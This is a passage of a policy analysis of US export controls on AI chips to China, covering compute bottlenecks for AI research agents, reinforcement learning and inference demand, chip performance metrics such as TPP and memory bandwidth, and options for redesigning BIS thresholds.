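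This argument is persuasive about whether Chinese laboratories can overtake American ones, but less so about whether they can keep up. If methods spread quickly in both directions, the side with more compute leads, but export controls that limit Chinese experiments do little to hold back Chinese methods, because Chinese laboratories can use American ones. Limiting experiments would matter more if American developers kept their methods secret. Chinese developers would then have to find the same methods themselves with a fraction of the experiments, while Americans could still read whatever the Chinese published. American developers already publish much less than they did in 2019.

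### When the researchers run on chips

Until recently, research labour meant people, and export controls don't limit how many engineers a country trains. AI systems that do research change this, because they need chips to run. Whitfill and Wu write total research labour as

L = H + A × K_inf ÷ c,

where H is the number of human researchers, K_inf is the compute available for inference and c is the compute needed to run one AI system that can do a researcher's job. With few chips, a developer can now be short of labour as well as experiments. Even if σ were as high as 2.58, it couldn't use AI researchers to escape a chip shortage, because the shortage would limit their number too.

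OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of work by AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices customers pay. Cunningham and colleagues cite another OpenAI figure showing that the share of research compute going to inference for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months.

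Suppose two laboratories each have 1,000 researchers and equally good models, but the second has a tenth of the chips, so the first runs 3,100 agents and the second runs 310. If an agent were worth as much as a person, the first laboratory would have 3.1 times as much research labour. If both then ran ten times as many agents, its advantage would grow to 7.8 times. With more agents still, it would approach the full tenfold gap in chips, because the human researchers would make up very little of either laboratory's labour.

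AI agents can't yet fully replace human researchers. At OpenAI, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully needed a person to step in at least once. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared agents with people at speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Each further 1 per cent of speed cost very roughly $2,500 in human labour. Agents found the first improvements cheaply, but Cunningham and colleagues report that they made little further progress after a few thousand dollars of spending. This result comes from a single run on a small model, but it suggests that spending more on inference can so far replace only a limited amount of research labour.

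OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. If agents write code almost instantly, researchers spend more time waiting for experiments. The number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but its supply of compute had also grown, so it's unclear how much the agents contributed.

Automated research could also help a developer that can't get more chips. If AI systems improve their own efficiency fast enough, progress could speed up even with fixed compute and human staff. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this requires each one-point gain on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities to raise research productivity by 15 per cent. Anthropic's staff reported working four times as fast with AI after a gain of 16 points, or about 9 per cent a point. Cunningham and colleagues think even that is an overestimate, but that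 the effect is growing.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, is more open to such an acceleration. In Tadepalli's model, it happens only if AI systems take over research tasks quickly enough and the compute needed to run them falls quickly enough. Each condition holds if its rate of return exceeds 1. For the compute condition, this means that each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles the work a given stock of chips can do. The central estimates of the rates are 3.45 for taking over tasks and 1.07 for reducing compute needs. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as a probability.

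The effect of export controls depends heavily on whether the lower return is above or below 1. If it is above 1, a country with a fixed stock of chips could keep accelerating, so the controls would give the leader a head start but wouldn't hold the follower back permanently. The leader would still accelerate from a larger base. If it is below 1, progress slows unless the stock of chips grows, and continued control over supply becomes more powerful. The estimate is 1.07, but its plausible range of 0.45 to 2.52 includes both cases.

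Tadepalli's model also leaves out experiment compute, so it can't show whether a shortage of experiments would stop the acceleration. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists ways round such a shortage: predicting large runs better from small ones, making experiments more efficient, and finding approaches that need less compute or no experiments. Automated researchers might be good at all of these, and a laboratory short of chips would have the most reason to use them for this work. But the same paper points out that existing estimates of the returns to AI research come from years when compute was growing rapidly, which makes it hard to separate the effect of better ideas from that of more chips.

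## What changes when compute moves from pretraining to reinforcement learning and inference?

AI agents that do research are part of a larger change in how developers use chips. Until 2024, most of the growth in training compute went into pretraining. Since OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, developers have also put growing amounts into reinforcement learning (RL) and into letting finished models work longer on each answer. The US controls began largely as an attempt to keep big training clusters out of China. Much of this newer work needs a great many chips, but not in one big cluster.

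### How a reasoning model uses compute

A reasoning model like R1 learns to write out its working through RL on questions whose answers a program can check. It attempts each question several times, and the software makes attempts that score above the average for their question more likely and the others less likely. In GRPO, the method DeepSeek used, the size of the adjustment for attempt i depends on

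A_i = (r_i − m) ÷ s,

where r_i is the attempt's score, say 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and m and s are the average and standard deviation of the scores for that question. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, m is 0.25 and s is 0.43, so each right attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are right, or all 16 wrong, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

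Generating the attempts is inference. It takes two operations per parameter for each token, while learning from a finished attempt takes six, so inference makes up only a quarter of the arithmetic. That share rises if the developer discards attempts the model can't learn from, or uses another model for scoring. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) counts the compute for generating, scoring and updating separately, because a single total in FLOP doesn't show how a developer divided its budget among them.

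Generating tokens takes a much larger share of the chips' time. The model has to finish each token before it can start the next, and the chips must fetch parameters from memory for each one, so their arithmetic units are often idle. When the model trains on a finished attempt, the chips can process all its tokens at once.

DeepSeek's figures for R1-Zero suggest that reinforcement learning used its chips much less efficiently than pretraining did. The model made about 5.3 million attempts during training. Assuming an average of 10,000 tokens per attempt, generating and learning from them took about 1.6 × 10²² operations. That would have taken 13,000 GPU-hours at the speed DeepSeek's chips reached in V3's pretraining, but DeepSeek reported 101,000. Most of the extra time probably went on slow generation and on waiting for the longest attempts to finish.

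The finished model then works the same way for its users. Rhodium Group notes that o1's performance improved when OpenAI gave it more time, and so more compute, to answer a question. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that the first reasoning models cost only about 1 per cent more to train than the models they were built from, but wrote chains of reasoning about 30 times as long. A company that already spent more on running its models than on training them could therefore spend far more to answer the same number of questions.

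Pretraining figures miss most of the benefit of this shift. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that the usual measure of pretraining, the error in predicting text, doesn't depend on RL. According to a Japanese summary of the article, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same pretraining error, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's index of capabilities and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 scores 12 points less than o3 despite having a clearly lower error.

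### Did the cheap period end?

Amodei called the early, cheap period of RL for reasoning a "crossover point" and expected it to end quickly. A chip shortage hardly matters in a stage that costs $1 million. Once the leaders were spending hundreds of millions on RL, followers would be unable to keep up.

Amodei was right about the cost, since R1's reinforcement learning took only about 5 per cent as many GPU-hours as V3's pretraining. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* (2025) puts the figure for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra below 1 per cent, although that model had also learned from R1's outputs.

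The leaders also scaled up quickly. OpenAI released o3 four months after o1 and trained it with ten times as much compute, a figure that almost certainly refers to RL compute. Epoch AI calculated that at this pace RL compute would catch up with the largest total training budgets, above 10²⁶ FLOP, in perhaps a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as overall training compute, about fourfold a year.

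Evidence from 2026 is more indirect. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best share of a budget to spend on RL rather than pretraining rises from about 20 per cent for a model with 50 million parameters to 28 per cent for one with 680 million. Frontier models are a thousand times larger, so the direction of the trend is more useful than the percentages. Kaplan also warned, in oaoage's account, that a cap on pretraining would push developers further into RL, which implies that there was still room to expand it in December 2026. There was also more money available to expand it, as Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023.

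If the crossover argument is right, followers should have fallen further behind as these budgets grew. R1 came out four months after OpenAI introduced o1. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026), the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and many of which are Chinese, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, slightly more than in October 2025.

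That average may understate how far the followers trail. It corresponds to 8 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight months apart. But an eight-month lag would be no worse than the one before the expensive period began, when Amodei thought V3 trailed American models by 7 to 10 months.

So the compute used for RL almost certainly rose, but by mid-2026 this had not stopped the followers from competing. They may have found enough chips, learned the methods from others or trained on the leaders' outputs. Chips also may not be the main limit on RL. Epoch AI warned in 2025 that developers might run short of hard problems with checkable answers, and a leader with ten times as many chips gains little from them if it has run out of problems to train on.

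### One large cluster or many small ones

In pretraining, all the chips work on the same step and have to combine their adjustments to the model before starting the next one. For a model of V3's size, this means exchanging hundreds of gigabytes every few seconds, which is why developers build large, tightly linked clusters. Inference doesn't require this exchange between all the chips, because each user's question is independent and any group of chips with enough memory to hold the model can answer it.

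RL needs both kinds of computing. The parameter updates require a tight cluster, but the attempts are independent of one another, like users' questions, so a distant site can generate them and send back the text. A 10,000-token attempt is some tens of kilobytes. The site also needs a new copy of the parameters from time to time. At one byte per parameter, sending V3's parameters over a 10-gigabit-per-second line would take about nine minutes.

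This shift makes scattered and weaker chips more useful. Amodei wanted to ban Nvidia's H20 partly because it was better at generating text than at training. Heim and Huang similarly argued that RL and generating synthetic training text depend more on a chip's memory, which the H20 had plenty of, than on its calculating speed.

The shift to reinforcement learning could also weaken the November 2026 rule on rented chips, which has a threshold of about 760 H100s. A developer might rent 500 from each of twenty unconnected operators and use them all to generate attempts for one training run. Whether that works will depend on how strictly BIS decides which data centres count as linked.

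Spreading the work out doesn't reduce the number of chips it takes. For inference, that number is roughly

chips = users × tokens per user per second ÷ tokens per chip per second.

Reasoning multiplies the number of tokens generated for each user, and agents that work for hours without supervision multiply it again. Better methods and chips increase the number of tokens each chip can generate.

### How many tokens can the world's chips produce?

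Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) tried to estimate compute supply and demand. It used a hypothetical case in which all the GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 ran one model, Kimi K2.6. These 3.4 million Blackwell chips made up about 40 per cent of the world's AI compute. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was the most capable open-weight model in May 2026. Epoch AI estimated how long the calculations and memory traffic would take, then corrected the estimates with measurements from 111 test runs.

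The number of tokens the chips can produce depends heavily on how much input the model has to process. With 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, which is typical of ordinary use, the chips could produce 20 billion output tokens a second. With 128,000 tokens of input, as when an agent works through a large codebase, they could produce only 500 million.

Demand is harder to measure. Epoch AI used the habits of heavy users, such as staff at Meta and Apple, to estimate that the world's software engineers could want between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. Demand seemed to be growing about tenfold a year, and supply 3.4-fold. The last column of this table uses those growth rates, with supply and demand starting at the same date.

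| Input per 1,000 tokens of output | Capacity, end of 2025 (output tokens per second) | Time until demand overtakes it |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 1.5 to 4.3 years |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 5 months to 3.2 years |
| 128,000 | 500 million | Already overtaken, or within 10 months |

These figures are very rough. The estimate leaves out more than half of the world's AI compute, but it also assumes that nobody uses the Blackwell chips for training. Supply has probably also grown more than 3.4-fold. In November 2026, Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold, while raw computing speed had grown only 2.6-fold. If demand grew tenfold, it would still grow faster than supply.

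The lower rows matter most because, according to *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), long sessions with agents now dominate commercial inference. But agents mostly reread text that the chips have already processed and stored, and in *AgentX*'s data the store could supply over 95 per cent of it. Epoch AI treated every request as new, so its figure for long inputs is probably too low.

This kind of shortage affects everyone. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic cut its users' quotas at peak hours, and expects the largest models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller ones. The export controls change each country's share of the supply. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that since 2022 about 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China.

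### DeepSeek rations its free users

On 16 November 2026, users of DeepSeek's free app and website began to report new limits, which the company's notices attributed to insufficient computing power. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* (2026) lists a daily quota, which some people used up in under two hours, and a maximum of about 40,000 characters per input. DeepSeek also cut off long conversations, which take the most computing power to continue, after seven days of inactivity, or sometimes three.

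The newspaper 21st Century Business Herald, in *DeepSeek成立以来首次限制免费用户* (2026), called these the company's first limits on free use, apart from a narrower measure in May against people who sent automated requests. The new limits did not affect developers who pay by the token.

Demand for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash had risen very fast. According to Yicai's Chinese report, the model processed 15.8 trillion tokens in the week of 14 September on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers reach many companies' models. In the week to 15 November it processed 59.2 trillion, more than any other model. OpenRouter can pass requests to several suppliers, so DeepSeek's own chips may not have handled all of them. The company had also had at least five partial outages since the start of October, one lasting five hours.

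The older export controls are a more likely cause of the limits than the American rule on rented chips. BIS announced that rule on the same day, but it was not yet in force, so it can hardly have caused them. Heim and Huang predicted in January 2025 that the older controls would hurt Chinese companies most in serving large numbers of users, and the limits fit that prediction.

The rationing doesn't prove that DeepSeek can't buy enough chips, because the company earns nothing from these users. It had no paid plan for the app, even though some of them said they would gladly pay. Its paying traffic also nearly quadrupled in two months, and any company in that position might cut back a free service. Lack of money is now a weaker explanation. Yicai cites reports that DeepSeek raised 105.5 billion yuan (about $15.6 billion) in October, much of it expected to go on computing. If the rationing continues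 well into 2027, after the company has had time to spend that money, a shortage of chips to buy will be the obvious reason.

### What a limit on scale would hinder

An industry insider told Yicai Global that DeepSeek may have to choose between training, its paid service and free chat. Most of the chip time in RL goes on inference, so the same chips can do any of these jobs, and answering users leaves less chip time for generating attempts to train the next model. A limit on China's total stock of chips therefore slows both training and deployment. The effect is gradual, because each additional chip, whether bought, rented or smuggled, adds a little capacity, and there is no threshold below which a project becomes impossible. The controls also have to last, because chips keep working for years and the stock builds up.

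Such a limit matters more for some uses than for others. Heim and Huang gave mass surveillance as an example of a use that a chip shortage would hinder. The table gives a rough check based on Epoch AI's capacity figures, assuming Kimi K2.6, Nvidia's Blackwell chips and work spread evenly over the day.

| Use | Output tokens per day | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reading 8,000 tokens about each of a billion people every day and writing 1,000 | 1 trillion | 2,000 |
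| The same, but reading 128,000 tokens about each person | 1 trillion | 80,000 |
| Giving 100 million office workers as much AI as Meta's staff use | 100 trillion | 670,000 |

A government could scan a billion people's messages with about as many chips as DeepSeek used to train V3. It would need more if it used weaker Chinese chips, but it could run the scans at night, when other demand is low. A shortage of chips would constrain only much more thorough surveillance, with a long file on each person or an agent assigned to each suspect. It would far sooner constrain large-scale office work, automated AI research, and hacking campaigns that use thousands of agents at once.

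A country with a small share of the chips could still run a lot of agents. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the hardware produced from 2025 to 2027 could run the best models for as many hours a week as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees work, or DeepSeek's cheaper V4 Pro for as many as 8 billion employees work. A tenth of that hardware running V4 Pro would match the hours of 800 million employees, though not necessarily their output. The controls can leave China with far fewer agents than the United States, or with worse ones, but China would still have many.

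Some harmful uses of AI need very little compute. Bogaart and colleagues report a test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, built working attacks on six versions of Firefox by studying security patches that had not yet reached users. Each attack cost about $1,000, which would rent eight chips for two and a half days at $2 per chip per hour. No realistic limit on China's total stock of chips would prevent use on that scale.

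## Which chip properties should a control measure when the bottleneck moves?

BIS decides whether a chip needs a licence mainly by measuring its technical properties. A chipmaker can therefore design a product that falls just below the limits, as Nvidia did with the H800 and again with the H20. Both times it cut the property that BIS measured and kept the rest. The H20 kept its fast memory, which became more valuable as developers moved compute into reinforcement learning and inference.

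### What BIS can measure

The simplest property is the arithmetic rate, the number of operations a chip can do each second. Most AI chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so BIS multiplies the rate by the length of the numbers:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length.

Total processing performance (TPP) is the number of trillions of operations a chip does per second, multiplied by the bit length of those operations. BIS used the same calculation in its 2022 rule without that name, and took the highest rate the manufacturer claims, with every arithmetic unit working at once. The H20 does 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368. The H100 does 1,979 trillion, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

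Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The H20 and the H100 both measure 814 square millimetres, and their densities are 2.9 and 19.4 respectively. Without a limit on density, a designer could avoid a limit on TPP by replacing one big chip with several small ones.

Chip-to-chip bandwidth is the speed of the links between chips, and it matters most when thousands of chips train one model. Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip can read its own memory. Memory capacity determines how much of a model, and how many users' conversations, a chip can hold. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. They fit on a server with eight H20s, which has 768 gigabytes of memory, but not on one with eight H100s, which has 640.

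These properties improve at different rates. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 17 months, while their memory size and bandwidth took about 3.3 to 3.4 years to double. At those rates, arithmetic becomes about 11 times faster over five years, while memory bandwidth grows less than threefold. Where older chips spent most of their time calculating, newer ones therefore spend a growing share of it waiting for data from memory.

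### A worked example

Engineers use a calculation called the roofline model to find out whether arithmetic or memory limits a job. They work out how long the chip needs to do the arithmetic and how long it needs to fetch the data, and the slower step sets the job's speed.

Take a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each. To write one token for one user, the chip has to read all 70 gigabytes from memory and do about 140 billion operations. The H100 reads 3,350 gigabytes a second, so it can write at most

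3,350 ÷ 70 ≈ 48 tokens a second.

The H100's arithmetic units could generate 14,000 tokens a second, but they are idle more than 99 per cent of the time, waiting for data from memory. The H20 reads 4,000 gigabytes a second from memory, which lets it generate 57 tokens a second. That makes it faster than the H100 at this task, with 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic capacity.

Operators reduce the waste by serving many users together, because the chip can read a parameter once and use it for all of them. For B users, the limit is

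tokens per second = the smaller of B × W ÷ M and P ÷ 2N,

where W is memory bandwidth, M the size of the model in bytes, P the arithmetic rate and N the number of parameters. The H20 runs out of arithmetic at 37 users and stays at 2,100 tokens a second however many more join. The H100 can keep going to almost 300 users and 14,000 tokens.

But each user's conversation also takes up memory, which the chip has to read for every new token. If each conversation takes up a gigabyte, then once the model is loaded, an H100 has room for only 10 users, an H20 for 26 and an H200 for 71.

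Reading a prompt is different, because the chip has the whole text in advance and can process all its tokens at once. With an 8,000-token prompt, the chip uses each parameter 8,000 times each time it loads it from memory, so arithmetic speed is the limit. Training also reuses each parameter for thousands of tokens or more per load. An H20 takes nearly seven times as long as an H100 for this kind of work.

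The specifications in this table are Nvidia's, and the last three rows apply the example to each chip at its peak speed.

| | H100 | H800 | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 15,832 | 15,832 | 2,368 | 15,832 |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 19.4 | 2.9 | 19.4 |
| Chip-to-chip bandwidth (GB/s) | 900 | 400 | 900 | 900 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 3,350 | 3,350 | 4,000 | 4,800 |
| Memory capacity (GB) | 80 | 80 | 96 | 141 |
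| Seconds to read an 8,000-token prompt | 0.57 | 0.57 | 3.8 | 0.57 |
| Tokens per second for one user | 48 | 48 | 57 | 69 |
| Tokens per second with memory full of users | 420 | 420 | 1,080 | 2,420 |

The H100 and the H200 have the same TPP, but in the last row the H200 does nearly six times as much work. The example exaggerates the difference, because a 70-gigabyte model almost fills an H100. Operators usually spread a model over several chips, which leaves more room for users and lets the H100 use more of its arithmetic capacity. But memory bandwidth matters more for mixtures of experts like V3, because different users' tokens go to different experts and the chips have to read more parameters for each batch.

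### Four rules and the chips that passed them

In October 2022 BIS set two limits, and a chip needed a licence only if it reached both. One was a TPP of 4,800, equivalent in BIS's example to 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second. The other was 600 gigabytes a second of traffic in and out of the chip. Nvidia's A100, the 2020 chip that the limits were evidently meant to catch, had a TPP of 4,992 and links that carried exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

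BIS left traffic to the chip's ordinary working memory out of the second limit. It treated communication between chips as the bottleneck, which made sense if it was worried about a huge training run on thousands of chips. But slower links alone were enough to exempt a chip from the rule, so the H800 passed even though its TPP was more than three times the TPP limit.

BIS dropped link speed as a criterion in October 2023, as the National Law Review noted, and made arithmetic the test. BIS explained that it wanted to catch chips below the old limits that were still useful for training advanced AI. It set two tiers for data-centre chips:

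- The strict tier covers a TPP of 4,800 or more, or a TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of at least 5.92.
- A lower tier covers a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of at least 3.2. Exporters to China could sell these chips without a licence if they notified BIS first and it didn't object within 25 days.

The density limits restrict small chips that would fall below the TPP threshold. If Nvidia had cut an H100 into five, each piece would have had a TPP of about 3,200, well below the 4,800 threshold, but its density would still have been 19.4. To get under the density limits, a chipmaker has to use a lot of expensive silicon for little computing power.

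Nvidia kept the H20 within the limits on computing performance and improved the properties that BIS did not limit. The chip's total processing performance of 2,368 is 1.3 per cent below the 2,400 limit, and its performance density of 2.9 is below the 3.2 limit. BIS had stopped limiting the links between chips, so Nvidia restored them to 900 gigabytes a second. It also gave the H20 more and faster memory than the H100. The H20 was poor for pretraining, as BIS intended, but very good for generating long chains of reasoning, which OpenAI's o1 made important less than a year after the rule.

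The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned to memory in December 2024, but controlled it as a component. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) covers high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which the law firm Thompson Hine describes as critical to both training and inference at scale. The rule applies to memory whose bandwidth divided by area exceeds 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, a limit low enough to cover all the HBM then in production. Some HBM below 3.3 on the same measure can still go to packaging plants in China if an American or allied company ships it and keeps count of it.

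This rule targeted Chinese chipmakers that buy HBM for their own accelerators. Once a manufacturer has built HBM into a chip, the limits for that chip apply instead. The H20 therefore stayed legal with 96 gigabytes of HBM, although its memory stacks would have needed a licence if exported on their own.

Some evidence suggests that the rule hit a real bottleneck. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire's study for the Council on Foreign Relations, cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could get as many as 1.5 million processor dies in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it lacked HBM. Those dies would have been enough for 750,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, which use two each. How long the shortage lasts depends on how quickly Chinese companies learn to make HBM.

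Memory bandwidth first became a criterion for controlling whole chips in April 2025, when the government told Nvidia that it needed an export licence for the H20 and for any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, link bandwidth or a combination of the two. This was the first time officials treated inference as the use to restrict, about 18 months after they published the limits that led Nvidia to design the H20.

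In the H200 rule of January 2026, BIS set thresholds for both arithmetic and memory bandwidth. A chip qualifies for case-by-case review only if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. BIS counts bandwidth to all the chip's working memory, wherever it sits, except traffic that already counts towards the links, so a designer can't avoid the limit by moving some of the memory further away. Exporters must also report link speed, memory capacity and power use, but BIS doesn't limit these.

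Both limits seem to be based on existing products more than on any theory of what is dangerous. AMD's MI325X, which BIS names as an example alongside the H200, has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000. The H200 is far below both limits. According to McGuire, it has 20 per cent more memory bandwidth than the B30A, the weakened Blackwell chip that President Trump had declined to let Nvidia sell to China. The H200 also contains a type of HBM that nobody may ship to China separately.

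The rule's other conditions may matter more than its technical limits. A chip qualifies only if it was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out. The cap on shipments to China depends on US sales of the same product, so a chip with no US customers has a cap of zero. Another chip designed only for China, like the H20, would seem to fail both conditions. BIS had found a way to stop redesigns, but the same rule approved chips far better than the ones it had previously banned.

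### Why no single number ranks chips

Huawei's new chips show the same problem from the buyer's side. Its September 2025 roadmap splits the Ascend 950 into two versions. The 950PR is for reading prompts and for recommendation systems, while the 950DT is for writing answers and for training. Both do a thousand trillion 8-bit operations a second, a TPP of 8,000. But the roadmap gives the 950PR a memory bandwidth of 1,600 gigabytes a second and the 950DT 4,000. In the worked example, the two would read a prompt equally fast, but the 950DT would write the answer two and a half times as fast.

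McGuire points out that both have a lower TPP than the older 910C, and suggests that Huawei may be struggling to make advanced chips in China. That may be true, but the lower TPP is weak evidence for it. The 910C reaches a TPP of about 12,800 with 16-bit numbers and can't work directly with the 8-bit format that DeepSeek uses for training. It would have to do that training in 16-bit arithmetic, at 800 trillion operations a second, so the 950 would be about 25 per cent faster even though the 910C's TPP is 60 per cent higher.

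TPP also does not measure how much of a chip's peak speed is achieved in practice. The 910C has about 80 per cent of the H100's TPP, but McGuire reports that DeepSeek's researchers found it performed only 60 per cent as well.

In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, the hardware analyst Ryan Cunningham (2026) compared Huawei's chips with Nvidia's GB300, a leading Blackwell chip, to test a remark from Liang Wenfeng's leaked talk. Liang said that DeepSeek had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's. The last column applies Cunningham's ratios to the 16,000 accelerators.

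| Measure | Ascend chips needed to match one GB300 | GB300s that 16,000 Ascend chips would match |
|---|---|---|
| Memory capacity and bandwidth | About 2 | 8,000 |
| Raw arithmetic and inference | 3 to 5 | 3,200 to 5,300 |
| Training a frontier model | 8 to 10 | 1,600 to 2,000 |

Liang's ratio of four to one is reasonable for inference but much too generous for training. The roofline model explains part of the difference. A GB300 has about five times the arithmetic throughput of a 950DT and twice the memory bandwidth. Inference depends on both, so the GB300's advantage there is about threefold.

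The training ratio is higher than either because of losses that chip specifications don't include. In a training cluster, one chip that fails or falls behind can delay thousands of others. Huawei has reported using about 30 per cent of its chips' peak arithmetic in a large training run, and Cunningham assumes that failures and restarts waste additional time.

These ratios are one analyst's engineering estimates, not side-by-side measurements of the two chips, and the 950DT was not due until late 2026. The inference ratio is better supported because Cunningham checked it against published tests of Nvidia's systems. The training ratio could fall quickly if Huawei's software and reliability improve, even with no change to the chips.

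### What BIS could do instead

BIS could limit arithmetic, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and the speed of links between chips together. The effect would depend more on how it combines the limits than on how many there are. If a chip needs a licence only when it exceeds every limit, each extra limit gives the maker another way to avoid the requirement, and the maker will cut whichever property its customers need least. If exceeding any one limit were enough, the H800 and the H20 would both have needed licences.

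A limit on a single property can also catch ordinary products, which often excel at one thing. A large network switch chip moves more than 6,000 gigabytes a second, ten times the 2022 limit on links, but does almost no AI arithmetic. A memory limit low enough to catch the 950PR's 1,600 gigabytes a second would also catch Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card with about 1,800. BIS would need exceptions for such products, and chipmakers could then design chips to qualify for them.

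In 2023, BIS exempted chips that were neither designed nor marketed for data centres, but only if their TPP was below 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card had a TPP of about 5,300, so exporters would have had to notify BIS before shipping it to China. Nvidia sold a slower version there instead, with a TPP of about 4,700. An exemption based on marketing is also easy to abuse, because buyers can put gaming cards in servers.

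More limits also make a rule harder to follow. After the 2022 rule, one commenter told BIS that only a small group of experts could fully understand it, and that smaller companies would either break it unknowingly or give up legal sales to be safe. BIS disagreed but simplified the calculation.

**Limits that move with the frontier.** A fixed limit falls further behind the best chips every year and eventually catches ordinary ones. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the H200 rule, its head, Jeffrey Kessler, said that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology". If the 4,800 limit of October 2022 had risen at the pace that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured for Nvidia's best chips, it would have reached about 23,000 by January 2026, close to the H200 rule's 21,000. BIS raised the limit in one step by about as much as an automatic formula would have raised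 it gradually, though exporters still need a licence for chips under the new limit.

A moving limit would be predictable and would spare gaming cards and other ordinary products. It would also let China buy better chips every year. That is acceptable if the aim is to keep a relative lead, but not if it is to deny a particular capability, because the permitted chips improve while the compute needed for that capability falls.

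BIS would also have to choose which property to index. Chips' arithmetic speed has grown much faster than their memory bandwidth, so a limit on bandwidth that rose at the same rate as arithmetic speed would soon be too high to restrict anything.

**Limits on total quantity.** According to McGuire, the best single measure of a country's AI hardware production is aggregate computing power, which is the performance of each chip multiplied by the number of chips. Limiting this total directly would make redesigns much less useful, since a buyer of slightly weaker chips could get only slightly more of them. Such a limit also suits inference and reinforcement learning, where developers can spread the work over many sites. McGuire estimates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. At that scale, the number of chips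 BIS allows matters more than whether each one passes a threshold.

But BIS still needs a unit to count in. The November 2026 threshold for rented chips is about 760 H100s, which have the same total TPP as about 5,100 H20s. Those H20s would have eight times as much memory bandwidth as the H100s. A quota in TPP would therefore favour chips built for inference, and one in memory bandwidth would favour chips built for training. BIS could set both quotas and stop exports when either is used up.

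The January cap on H200 sales is a weak version of a quantity limit. It applies to each product separately, so each additional qualifying product adds its own allowance. The allowance is based on American sales since the product's launch, so a popular older chip gets a large one. A proper national quota would require officials to know how many chips China already has, including smuggled and rented ones.

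BIS does require careful counting of the HBM it allows into packaging plants. If more than 1 per cent of the memory units sent to a plant are missing from the finished chips, the exporter has to explain the gap before it ships more. That works for a few plants with regular deliveries, but it would be much harder for millions of chips in data centres, some of them in countries that don't share American aims.

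BIS could require a licence for every data-centre accelerator, whatever its specifications, and decide each case on the customer and the quantity. Nvidia would then gain nothing from designing a chip just below a control threshold, and BIS wouldn't have to guess which property will matter in three years.

Of these options, requiring a licence for every accelerator would cost the most in lost sales. Companies would have to wait for decisions even on modest chips that run shops' recommendation systems or hospitals' scanners. Some customers would choose Huawei simply because it can promise delivery. One commenter warned BIS in 2023 that controls on less sensitive goods push foreign manufacturers to design American parts and technology out of their products. BIS rejected that argument for the rules it was then defending, but the argument would be much stronger against a requirement this broad.

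Quantity limits with an either-or threshold seem to best match how developers now use chips, and they would probably do less damage to ordinary trade than broad capture. But all four options cover only chips that fall under American law. BIS can't set a TPP limit for an Ascend chip that Huawei designs and has made in China. It can only restrict what goes into the chip, as it did with HBM, and the machines that make it.

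## Do controls on chipmaking equipment hold up better when the important chips change?

Controls on chipmaking equipment might keep working when the important kind of chip changes, because the same machines print the fine patterns of both training and inference chips. A factory with too few of these machines makes fewer chips of both kinds.

### How a factory makes an accelerator

Engineers first lay out the chip's circuits with specialised design software. Huawei is good at this. According to CSIS, Huawei had an AI chip ready for TSMC to manufacture in 2020, before American sanctions cut it off.

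The next stage, lithography, prints the circuits. A machine projects a pattern of light onto a silicon disc, called a wafer, that has a light-sensitive coating. Each wafer holds many copies of the chip, called dies. The narrowest line that the machine can print in one exposure is about

width ≈ k × λ ÷ NA,

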